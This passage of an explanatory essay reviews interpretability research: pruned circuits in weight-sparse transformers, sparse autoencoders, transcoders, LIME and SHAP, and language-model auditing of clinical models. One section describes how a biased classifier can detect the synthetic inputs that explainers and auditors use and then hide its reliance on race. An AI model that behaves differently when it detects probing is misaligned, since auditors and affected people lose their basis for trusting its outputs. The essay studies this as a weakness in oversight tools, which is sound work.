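Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, and a high average signals that one list is inside another. If an open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average only 0.05, which is less than one among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full model did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.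 This is good evidence that the circuit reflects how the full model works, because the researchers used it to predict errors they had not yet seen.

The researchers chose the three circuits they studied closely because these looked simple, and each took about a day of one person's time. For the bracket circuit, they also removed some nodes by hand and rescaled others to compensate.

### Sixteen times smaller

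On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits with the same task loss in an ordinary model. The two models were about equally good at predicting Python code in general.

Making a model of a given size sparser shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting code. Widening the model with the number of nonzero weights held fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

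Counting edges favours sparse models, because the same number of nodes will have fewer edges between them if most weights are zero. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers. Their circuits then had about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes. Zhang removed the weights after training, whereas Gao and colleagues' models had learned to work without them, so the result may not carry over. Even so, the 16-fold figure needs support from a count of nodes.

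Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were necessary. When they fixed a circuit's nodes at their average values and left the rest of the model running, the model became much worse at the task. Circuits from sparse models don't always pass this test. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 and extracted circuits for four tasks. For two of the tasks, removing the circuit did almost no harm or even helped. However, only about 68% of this model's weights were zero, so it was much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' models.

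Passing the test shows that the full model relies on the circuit's nodes. The model may also rely on other nodes, and the circuit's nodes may function differently when the rest of the model is running.

### A circuit for a task that makes no sense

In February 2026, the researcher Jacob Drori reported a replication using models trained on short, simple stories. He pruned them for three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence
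- choosing "him" or "her" in sentences with two names
- choosing a question mark or a full stop.

He counted nodes rather than edges, and the main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on the first two tasks. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then checked whether the circuits were faithful. He changed the first task so that the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which makes no sense in English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so a circuit's size is somewhat informative. But a small, accurate circuit is poor evidence that the model performs the task in that way, or at all.

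Some nodes also played different roles in the circuit and the full model. One was active for men's names in the full model, with positive values, but for women's names in the circuit, with negative values. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. An attention head focused on the name in the full model but gave every token the same weight in the circuit. The circuit still worked because the only values the circuit kept were close to zero everywhere except at names. The circuit therefore doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

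### Right answers from the wrong rule

Drori's test with two names shows how a circuit can mislead someone who uses it to predict behaviour. The task is to choose the pronoun that refers to the first person in the sentence. Drori pruned using only sentences with one man's name and one woman's name, and two rules give the right answer for all of these.

| Sentence | Correct | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
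|---|---|---|---|
| When Leo fell, Mia helped … | him | him | him |
| When Rita fell, Mia helped … | her | her | him |

The full model was right 89% of the time when the names differed in gender and 81% of the time when they didn't, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender. They implemented the second rule, which the full model does not follow. Other runs with the same settings produced circuits that behaved quite differently on the same sentences.

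### How rescaling helps a small circuit

Pruned circuits also benefit from the rescaling that a transformer applies to its final activations just before it computes logits. This step uses LayerNorm, which also restored hidden features in SoLU models, or a close variant.

Suppose eight nodes in the full model each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 4, and the whole list has a size of 10. Rescaling divides by the size, which leaves 4 / 10 = 0.4. A circuit that keeps only one of the eight nodes adds 0.5. But pruning has also removed most of the other numbers in the list, so its size might now be 1. Rescaling then leaves 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, so the one node appears to do more than all eight did in the full model.

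When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. These circuits did better on sentences with two names of the same gender in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so fixing the divisor doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang found that circuits in pruned image classifiers looked smaller than circuits in the original classifiers when nothing limited the rescaling. Gao and colleagues further improved their circuits' results by fitting an extra scale and shift to the final logits, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

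### What Drori's results count against

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that training with sparse weights is a mistake. He proposes settling on a measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

Drori's own circuits may be less faithful than OpenAI's. He set unused nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, and he later thought averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the simple "he" or "she" task would have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues also checked three circuits by hand, and Drori's results don't undermine their successful prediction about long lists. The 16-fold figure is more open to doubt because it depends on automatic pruning for all 20 tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass a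 stricter test, in which an irrelevant node can take any value it had during training.

### Switching off the worst possible combination

Pruning switches off all the discarded nodes together, so their effects can cancel out. Suppose one node adds 3 to the right answer's logit and another subtracts 3. Switching off both leaves the logit unchanged, so pruning may discard them as irrelevant. But both are part of the computation, since switching off either one alone would change the logit by 3.

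One remedy is to switch off many different combinations of the supposedly irrelevant parts. Researchers can choose the combinations at random or search for the one that does the most damage (adversarial ablation). Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried this on a small ordinary language model whose weights they had split into about 10,000 components. Given "The princess lost", the full model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They searched in three ways for the components responsible for this prediction.

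| Pruning method | Components kept | Probability of "her" under adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off all the others at once | 6 | below 0.0005 |
| Switch off random combinations | 14 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial combinations | 150 | 0.443 |

With all the other components turned off, the six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. This higher probability is a warning sign, because the six left out components that favour other words. The six formed two paths, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other detecting that a pronoun might follow "lost". This simple explanation was partly right, since both paths also appeared among the 150 components, but it omitted most of the computation.

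Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same flaw affects much of the research on circuits. They warn that full resistance to adversarial ablation may be too strict a requirement, because the search can exploit random noise in parts of the network that hardly matter. They suggest requiring only enough resistance to withstand the ablations people are likely to perform. Even then, the more faithful account is much harder to read, and they did not try to explain all 150 components.

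### What single weights respond to

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied sparse training without pruning for particular tasks. They tested whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

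Each rule had to pass two checks. For the first, called recovery, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance came back. For the second, called inverse, they restored it only where the rule did not apply, which should have recovered very little. If removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units, and restoring it under the rule leaves the loss 1 unit too high, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 8 units too high, the inverse is 0.2. The score is

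min(recovery, 1 − inverse) = min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8

A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75. The rule could apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applied would recover everything without explaining anything. The researchers then tested the rules on new text. In the strictest version, a weight had to pass reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Nonzero weights passing on one new sample | Passing reliably on ten |
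|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (ordinary) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they have the same design and training data and differ only in sparsity. This comparison supports his view that sparse training can be useful even if the pruning is flawed. The pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

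Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models. Some may have failed because the rules could describe only nearby tokens and not, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit matters only inside an open string. Its best rule scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could use tokens up to eight positions back.

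Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases. Testing one weight at a time can also miss weights that compensate for one another, as the six neurons that make a model choose a word starting with a vowel sound after "an" do.

### A readable design that still needs explaining

Anyone can follow the bank's points table from the inputs to the decision without further analysis, but nobody reads a weight-sparse transformer that way. Researchers instead choose a task, prune the trained model and work out what the remaining nodes do, or they have a language model write rules for the transformer's weights. These are post-hoc methods, much like those used to trace circuits in ordinary models, and they can be unfaithful in the same ways. The same is true of a related design that limits active neurons instead of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov,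 Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) found its small circuits by ablation after training.

Gao and colleagues hope that people will eventually be able to trace circuits by following the connections, without first choosing a task. They are optimistic about doing this for the quotation-mark circuit, which uses 9 of the 41 edges of its four main components. They expect the bracket circuit to be hard to trace without examples of the task. Its main components have 283 edges, and the parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217.

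### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in sparse models are scattered irregularly. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for multiplying blocks are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap, but they argue that even a chip built for sparse models could not close it, because the extra wiring would take up space.

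*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* concludes that its models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". In an announcement with the same title, the team gives its main aim as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed the cost and difficulty of keeping larger models readable as unsolved problems.

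Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model to match the ordinary model layer by layer, along with maps that translate activations between the two. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest training such sparse models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, instead of explaining everything a frontier model does.

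Yan and colleagues start with a trained GPT-2 instead of training a sparse model from scratch. They approximate each of its main weight matrices by the product of two sparse ones. After further training, the resulting model predicted text about as well as their sparse-trained model, using 21 million training tokens instead of 2.9 billion. Its circuits passed the necessity test on all four tasks, including the two that the sparse-trained model had failed. The method needs much less training because it explains an ordinary model after training instead of building a readable one.

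## Do post-hoc explanations hold up better?

The failures of architectures designed to be interpretable would favour post-hoc explanation only if post-hoc methods passed the same kinds of test. Rudin objected that a separate explanation can be wrong without anyone noticing. Researchers have since found such errors in several methods, including those now used most on language models. Post-hoc methods do better when researchers treat the results as guesses and check them on the model.

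### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

In 2018, researchers proposed a simple test for saliency maps. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, starting from the final layers, and drew the maps again. The randomised network could no longer recognise anything, so maps that showed what the original had learned should have changed a great deal. Some methods' maps hardly changed. The researchers compared these maps to edge detection, which outlines objects without a trained network. People can't judge saliency maps by eye, because a map that outlines a dog looks like a good explanation of the answer "dog" whether or not it reflects what the network learned.

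Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the randomization test is a poor way to rank methods, though they did not dispute that a map should depend on the weights. Maps of pure noise get excellent scores because two random patterns hardly resemble each other. A good map should also keep some of its pattern when only the later layers change. For example, if the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever the later layers do. Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of images to check whether the parts a map marked as important affected the output. In this comparison, Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on the randomization test, beat several methods that do well on it.

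### How a biased model can hide from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP produce lists like the one in Ana's letter, with a number for each item. To explain Ana's refusal, LIME would make many altered copies of her file, run the bank's network on them and fit a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP takes its weighting from game theory, so that the contributions add up to the difference between Ana's prediction and the average prediction.

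Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the altered copies don't look like real people. LIME adds random noise to every value, so a copy might have 2.3 prior offences. They built a classifier that exploits this:

- If a record looks real, predict from race alone.
- If it looks altered, predict from an irrelevant feature.

On real records from the Broward County data, the classifier designed to fool LIME made exactly the same predictions as one that labelled every Black defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. Yet LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set. In one example, its weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and its weight for the irrelevant feature from 0 to 0.42. A version designed to fool SHAP kept race out of first place for 84% of defendants, though it matched the racist classifier on only 91% of real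 records.

This attack requires a dishonest developer, so it doesn't show how often LIME and SHAP mislead people about ordinary models. But regulators need explanations most when they can't trust the developer. Regulators could have exposed this classifier without using any explanation method, by comparing its predictions for real Black and white defendants.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

LIME and SHAP treat the model as a sealed box. Much current research on language models looks inside, often with sparse autoencoders. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, the autoencoder approximates a model's activations as a weighted sum:

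activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant

Each d is a direction, a list of numbers as long as the activations, and stands for one feature. Each z is the strength of that feature in the current text, and most are zero. One part of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the strengths from the activations. The other part, the decoder, contains the directions and adds them up. In the standard design, training minimises

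squared error + λ × sum of the strengths

so it favours explanations that use few features. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations (1.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could combine the first direction at strength 1.2 with the second at 1.6, or use the third alone at strength 2. Both are exact, but the strengths add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so training prefers the single feature.

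Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, whose activations are lists of 2,304 numbers. Researchers then label the features based on the texts that activate them, as they do with neurons.

The sum of SAE features never exactly matches the model's activations. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* explains that researchers who build circuits from these features add an error term for whatever the features miss. This term corresponds to the residual in a model with readable concepts, and anyone who reports coverage has to count it.

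### Clear features in a network that has learned nothing

The randomisation test that some saliency maps failed also works for sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomised models, had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and tested how well the descriptions predicted the features' activations.

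In the larger models, features from randomised networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, and the descriptions then did little better than guessing.

A randomised transformer still starts with a fixed list of numbers for each token, and its random layers preserve much of that information. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on the word "apple". Labelling that feature "the word apple" is correct, but the label describes the input text rather than anything the network has learned to compute.

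Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract, while those in randomised models mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. They don't conclude that features from trained models are meaningless, and they cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. The usual scores don't capture this difference because they measure only whether a description fits.

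### Finding 7% of the features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They set four kinds of autoencoder to learn the correct number of features.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four kinds accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, which allows a fixed number of features to be active at a time, recovered 43%. They found almost only the most common features, so an auditor looking for something a model rarely does would probably miss it. In a simpler case where all features were equally common, the fourth kind found 99.9% of them.

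Korznikov and colleagues then returned to real language models and restricted what the autoencoders could learn. One baseline kept every direction fixed at its random starting value, and another kept the encoder fixed instead. A looser baseline let the directions move only a limited distance from where they started. The scores below compare ordinary autoencoders with these baselines.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Restricted baseline |
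|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept, such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The matches are less damaging than they look, because they come mainly from the looser baseline. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Within that limit, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature perpendicular to its starting point. That is far above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, so this baseline can learn a great deal. When the directions were fixed, reconstruction fell to 0.58.

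The fully fixed baselines still did surprisingly well on some tests. In one comparison, the best single feature from a baseline with random directions detected known concepts with 70% accuracy, the same as the best feature from an ordinary autoencoder. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

The editing test matters most for people who rely on interventions. In one example, researchers replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74, while those with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Software learns which strengths to replace, and with so many to choose from, it can often find a combination that works. So a successful edit is only weak evidence that the model uses those features,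 unless random directions do clearly worse.

Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a case for abandoning them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard set of tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. He found the rest noisy and not very good at distinguishing better autoencoders from worse ones, so similar scores may hide real differences.

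### What are the features still good for?

Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practical use. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built on autoencoder features with simpler methods. The features sometimes helped on individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

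Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that such studies mostly test how well autoencoders handle concepts people already know. If the bank's auditors suspect that its network uses postcodes, they can train a probe for postcodes directly. But if they have no idea what might be biasing the decisions, an autoencoder can give them a list of possibilities without anyone having to specify what to look for.

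This is a reasonable defence, and a list of candidates can be useful even if many turn out to be wrong. But the auditors would still have to test each candidate on the network, since features from a randomised model can have equally good descriptions. They also couldn't conclude that the network doesn't use a feature because it is missing from the list.

### Two steps that look like one

A list of features doesn't show how a model computes one feature from another. Researchers trace this with transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can contribute directly to the output of every later layer. This keeps circuits small, because a feature that persists through ten layers appears only once. But the circuit describes the transcoder, and researchers have to assume that the original model works the same way.

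*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests that assumption on a network whose workings the researchers set by hand. The network takes four yes-or-no inputs and checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. It does this in two steps:

1. The first layer checks each pair separately.
2. The second layer adds the results, subtracts 1 and turns negative totals into zero. If both pairs differ, it outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one does, it outputs 1 − 1 = 0.

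The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but used no second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four combinations for which the answer is yes and wrote the final answer directly. A reader of this circuit would think that the network computes the answer in one step, but cutting the link between the real network's two layers stops it from computing the answer. An ordinary transcoder, trained on the same network with separate features for each layer, captured the second step.

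The cause is the penalty that keeps circuits small. It increases with each active feature, but only slightly when a feature already in use also writes to another layer. If one feature writes to two layers with a strength of 1 each, the penalty is based on √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. For two separate features, it would be based on 1 + 1 = 2. Training therefore favours the shortcut even when the model doesn't use it.

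A network with 16 inputs is unusually easy to replace with a table, and a similar table for a language model might be impossibly large. One reader also objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, which the experiment didn't test. The evidence from real models is suggestive but weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits from a cross-layer transcoder attributed almost everything to the first two layers, while those from separate transcoders spread the attribution evenly across layers.

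The two tools also gave different explanations of how the model completes a well-known software licence with the word "sell". In the cross-layer circuit, the model appeared to have memorised the text. The separate transcoders found features for present-tense verbs in general. Turning these features down made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers invented. This supports the second explanation, though the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows for certain how the model does it.

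Separate transcoders can be unfaithful too. In an example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a one-layer network computes absolute values, and a transcoder can produce the right outputs by a different method from the network's.

### Many explanations of one network

Even if an explanation matches a model perfectly, it may not settle how the model works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR by checking for "a or b, but not both", or for "a without b, or b without a". The network was small enough for them to search for every circuit that could explain it.

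They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 different readings in which every neuron's activations consistently matched some logical step. They then started with two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, in which changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the matching neurons.

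The researchers tested each of the 85 circuits with the rest of the network removed. This is an easy test, so some of the circuits may be artefacts. Pruned circuits in weight-sparse models pass a similar test even when they don't reflect the full model. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed intervention tests.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks reduced the number, so large models that do many things may have fewer competing explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

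Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts what the model does and lets people control it. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to fix a fault. It's less satisfactory for Ana, who could receive two incompatible reasons for her refusal that had both passed every test. The bank's choice among equally accurate points tables is a different problem, because once it has chosen a table, there is no doubt about how the table produced the decision.

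### Auditing a model by asking it questions

An auditor can avoid some of these difficulties by studying only what a model does. In November 2026, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well a language model could do this. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability. The models included neural networks, boosted trees, logistic regressions and explainable boosting machines. They then made 24 copies with one flaw in each:

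- eight predicted too low a risk for some group of patients
- eight reversed the effect of a known risk factor
- eight had a sudden, implausible jump in risk.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, without being told which had flaws. It could test a model on any invented patients but received only the predictions. Liu and Yang decided in advance how its reports would be judged.

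GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. Because the three audits of each model always agreed, the effective sample size is 24, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%.

It also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang set a test for these reports that mostly required an average effect of at least 0.25 on the logit. Of the 1,089 reports they could check, 60% failed, and they later looked at why.

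| Result of checking the report on the model | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 40% |
| Present, but too small to pass | 38% |
| Present only for some patients | 7% |
| Not found | 15% |

Outright false reports were therefore much rarer than the 60% suggests, but a hospital would still have a long list to sort through. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. The order of the list helps only if there is a serious flaw to find. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it. In the audits of models without a planted flaw, the first problem listed passed the check 6 times and did not exist in the model 11 times.

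The explainable boosting machines drew the most reports, an average of 22.5 per audit compared with 4.1 for the neural networks. These additive models have curves made of small steps, and GPT-6 Astra reported many of them as problems. The auditor still had to decide which features mattered, even though the curves were readable.

The test was easier than a real audit in some ways. The instructions named the three kinds of problem, and the flaws were large. A script written to find exactly these flaws found all 24, and none of its reports failed the check. The models also weren't designed to hide anything. A developer could use the trick that fooled LIME to make a model give innocent answers whenever the patients looked invented, and Liu and Yang didn't test for that. An auditor could guard against it by including real patient records among the queries.

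GPT-6 Astra was less successful at finding medical knowledge in the models. It listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models, and 11% of them held up in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. Most of the others were probably noise that the models had learned, which a faithful description of the models would also include.

### Which faults come from explaining afterwards?

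Misleading labels affect both approaches, as with SoLU neurons and autoencoder features. Both can also leave out real parts of a computation when the method rewards small explanations, as pruning and cross-layer transcoders do.

A post-hoc explanation can also describe a connection that doesn't exist in the model. That can't happen in the last step of a concept bottleneck model, where changing a score changes the answer even if the score's name is misleading. For the same reason, that step has only one correct explanation, although people may still disagree about what the scores mean. A developer can't make the model ignore its scores during an audit, the way Slack and colleagues' classifier ignored race.

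A practical advantage of post-hoc methods is that nobody has to rebuild the model when they fail. A bank that discovers its concept scores leak has to train a new model and may lose accuracy, but if its auditors discover that a LIME explanation was misleading, they can keep the same network and try another method or test the suspected cause directly.

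## Can interpretability be built into frontier models?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The readable designs described so far are either too small to match them or too hard to scale. SoLU helped less in the largest model tested, and weight-sparse transformers need at least 100 times as much computing power as ordinary ones. The most developed attempt at a readable general language model is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Madsen and colleagues wrote their five conditions for inherent interpretability to describe it.

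### From hidden state to output score

Most language models write one token after another. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks, called masks, and repeatedly fills in the one it is most confident about until the block is full. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because masks appear throughout the model's training. Replacing a word in the prompt with a mask is therefore a fair way to find out how much that word mattered.

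Inside the model, 32 transformer layers turn the text into a list of 4,096 numbers at each position, called the hidden state. An ordinary model computes its logits directly from this list. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

hidden state = supervised concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The supervised concepts are 33,732 topics, tones and similar properties that had labels before training began, such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". A small network scores each one between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each score by the concept's direction, a list of 4,096 numbers learned in training, and adds up the results. A second network does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any position.

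The example below uses invented values and a hidden state of only two numbers. One possible next word is "landlord", whose logit is 2 × the first number + 1 × the second.

| Part | Score × direction | Contribution to "landlord" |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised concept, "tenancy law" | 0.8 × (1.0, 0.5) = (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 |
| Discovered concept | 0.6 × (1.5, 0.5) = (0.9, 0.3) | 2.1 |
| Residual | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 |
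| Hidden state | (2.0, 1.0) | 5.0 |

The contributions add up exactly to the logit because the residual is defined as the remainder. Random directions plus a remainder would add up just as exactly, and so does a sparse autoencoder with its error term. As long as the residual is included, the split doesn't change the model's output. The split matters only when someone edits a concept and holds the residual fixed.

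Steerling-8B differs from an autoencoder added afterwards in how it was trained. Madsen and colleagues trained the concepts together with the rest of the model and rewarded the discovered concepts for capturing what the supervised ones missed. They also switched off parts of the residual at random so that the model couldn't rely on it.

They would have preferred to leave out the residual. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described an earlier version without one that was nearly as accurate as an ordinary model. But when Madsen and colleagues compared the two versions at about 1.5 billion parameters, the one without a residual was much worse at predicting text. It scored 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings where guessing scores 25%. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026),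 reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several tasks. These results are compatible because a model trained with a residual can still work after it is removed.

### Where 33,000 labels came from

A concept model needs labelled training data, and nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand. Guide Labs used other language models to label the data in three stages.

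1. Software split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model tagged each passage with its topic, purpose, tone and minor details, which produced 14 million different tags.
2. The software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that didn't hang together. A language model named the rest, and near-duplicates were merged.
3. The team trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to any passage, then ran it on 1.5 trillion tokens of training text.

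The labels are noisy. A language model rated the concepts assigned to new passages at an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is at least slightly present.

Madsen and colleagues also checked whether people recognised the concepts. Nine people looked at lists of words typical of passages that shared a concept, and found a recognisable concept 55% of the time and noise 17% of the time. Eight people then rated possible names for some of the lists without knowing where the names came from. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and between 2.1 and 2.7 for names borrowed from neighbouring concepts.

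This is good evidence that the names suit the passages, but not much evidence about Steerling-8B, because the participants judged words from the training text and not anything the model computed.

Each label also applies to a whole passage, so training has to combine the scores of the tokens in it:

passage score = 1 − (1 − first token's score) × (1 − second token's score) × …

If three tokens score 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the passage scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. A high score on any one token is enough to match the label, so the concept needn't respond to the words that express it. The bird photographs had a similar problem because their labels described the species, not the individual photograph. Guide Labs later trained the model on about 400 million tokens with labels for individual tokens, but used this data to teach it to respond when someone turns a concept up.

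### How much of a prediction do the labelled concepts carry?

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by adding up the sizes of the three contributions, ignoring minus signs, and calculating the share that comes from concepts. For "landlord", coverage is (2.0 + 2.1) / 5.0 = 82%. Coverage averaged 87.6% on text the model hadn't seen, and 89.3% after the team trained the model to follow instructions.

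Ignoring minus signs keeps coverage below 100%, but it can make the residual look unimportant. Suppose the supervised concepts contribute 10, the discovered concepts −9 and the residual 1. Coverage is (10 + 9) / (10 + 9 + 1) = 95%, but the residual supplies half of the final score, which is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2.

A bigger problem is that the 87.6% includes both supervised and discovered concepts, and Madsen and colleagues don't report them separately. *Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026), an engineer's account of running the model on a desktop machine, gives a split for one sentence, "Python is a popular programming language". Supervised concepts accounted for only 7% to 18% of each token, and discovered concepts for most of the rest. This was an informal test of a single sentence, so it can't establish an average. If it is at all typical, most of what passes through the concepts passes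 through discovered ones, which nobody labelled in advance.

Discovered concepts get their names after training. Guide Labs names each one after the tokens its direction promotes most, according to *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026). The company found concepts for British spelling, typing errors and "you" in six languages. On a measure of coherence, discovered concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 and supervised ones between 0.35 and 0.45.

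This is post-hoc labelling, and as with neurons and autoencoder features, the name may describe only part of what the concept does.

### Does a score mean what its label says?

Madsen and colleagues regard leakage as a risk and train against it. They reward scores that match the labels and penalise overlap between supervised and discovered concepts. For much of training, they also sometimes replace the model's scores with the true labels, so that later steps can't learn to depend on anything hidden in the scores.

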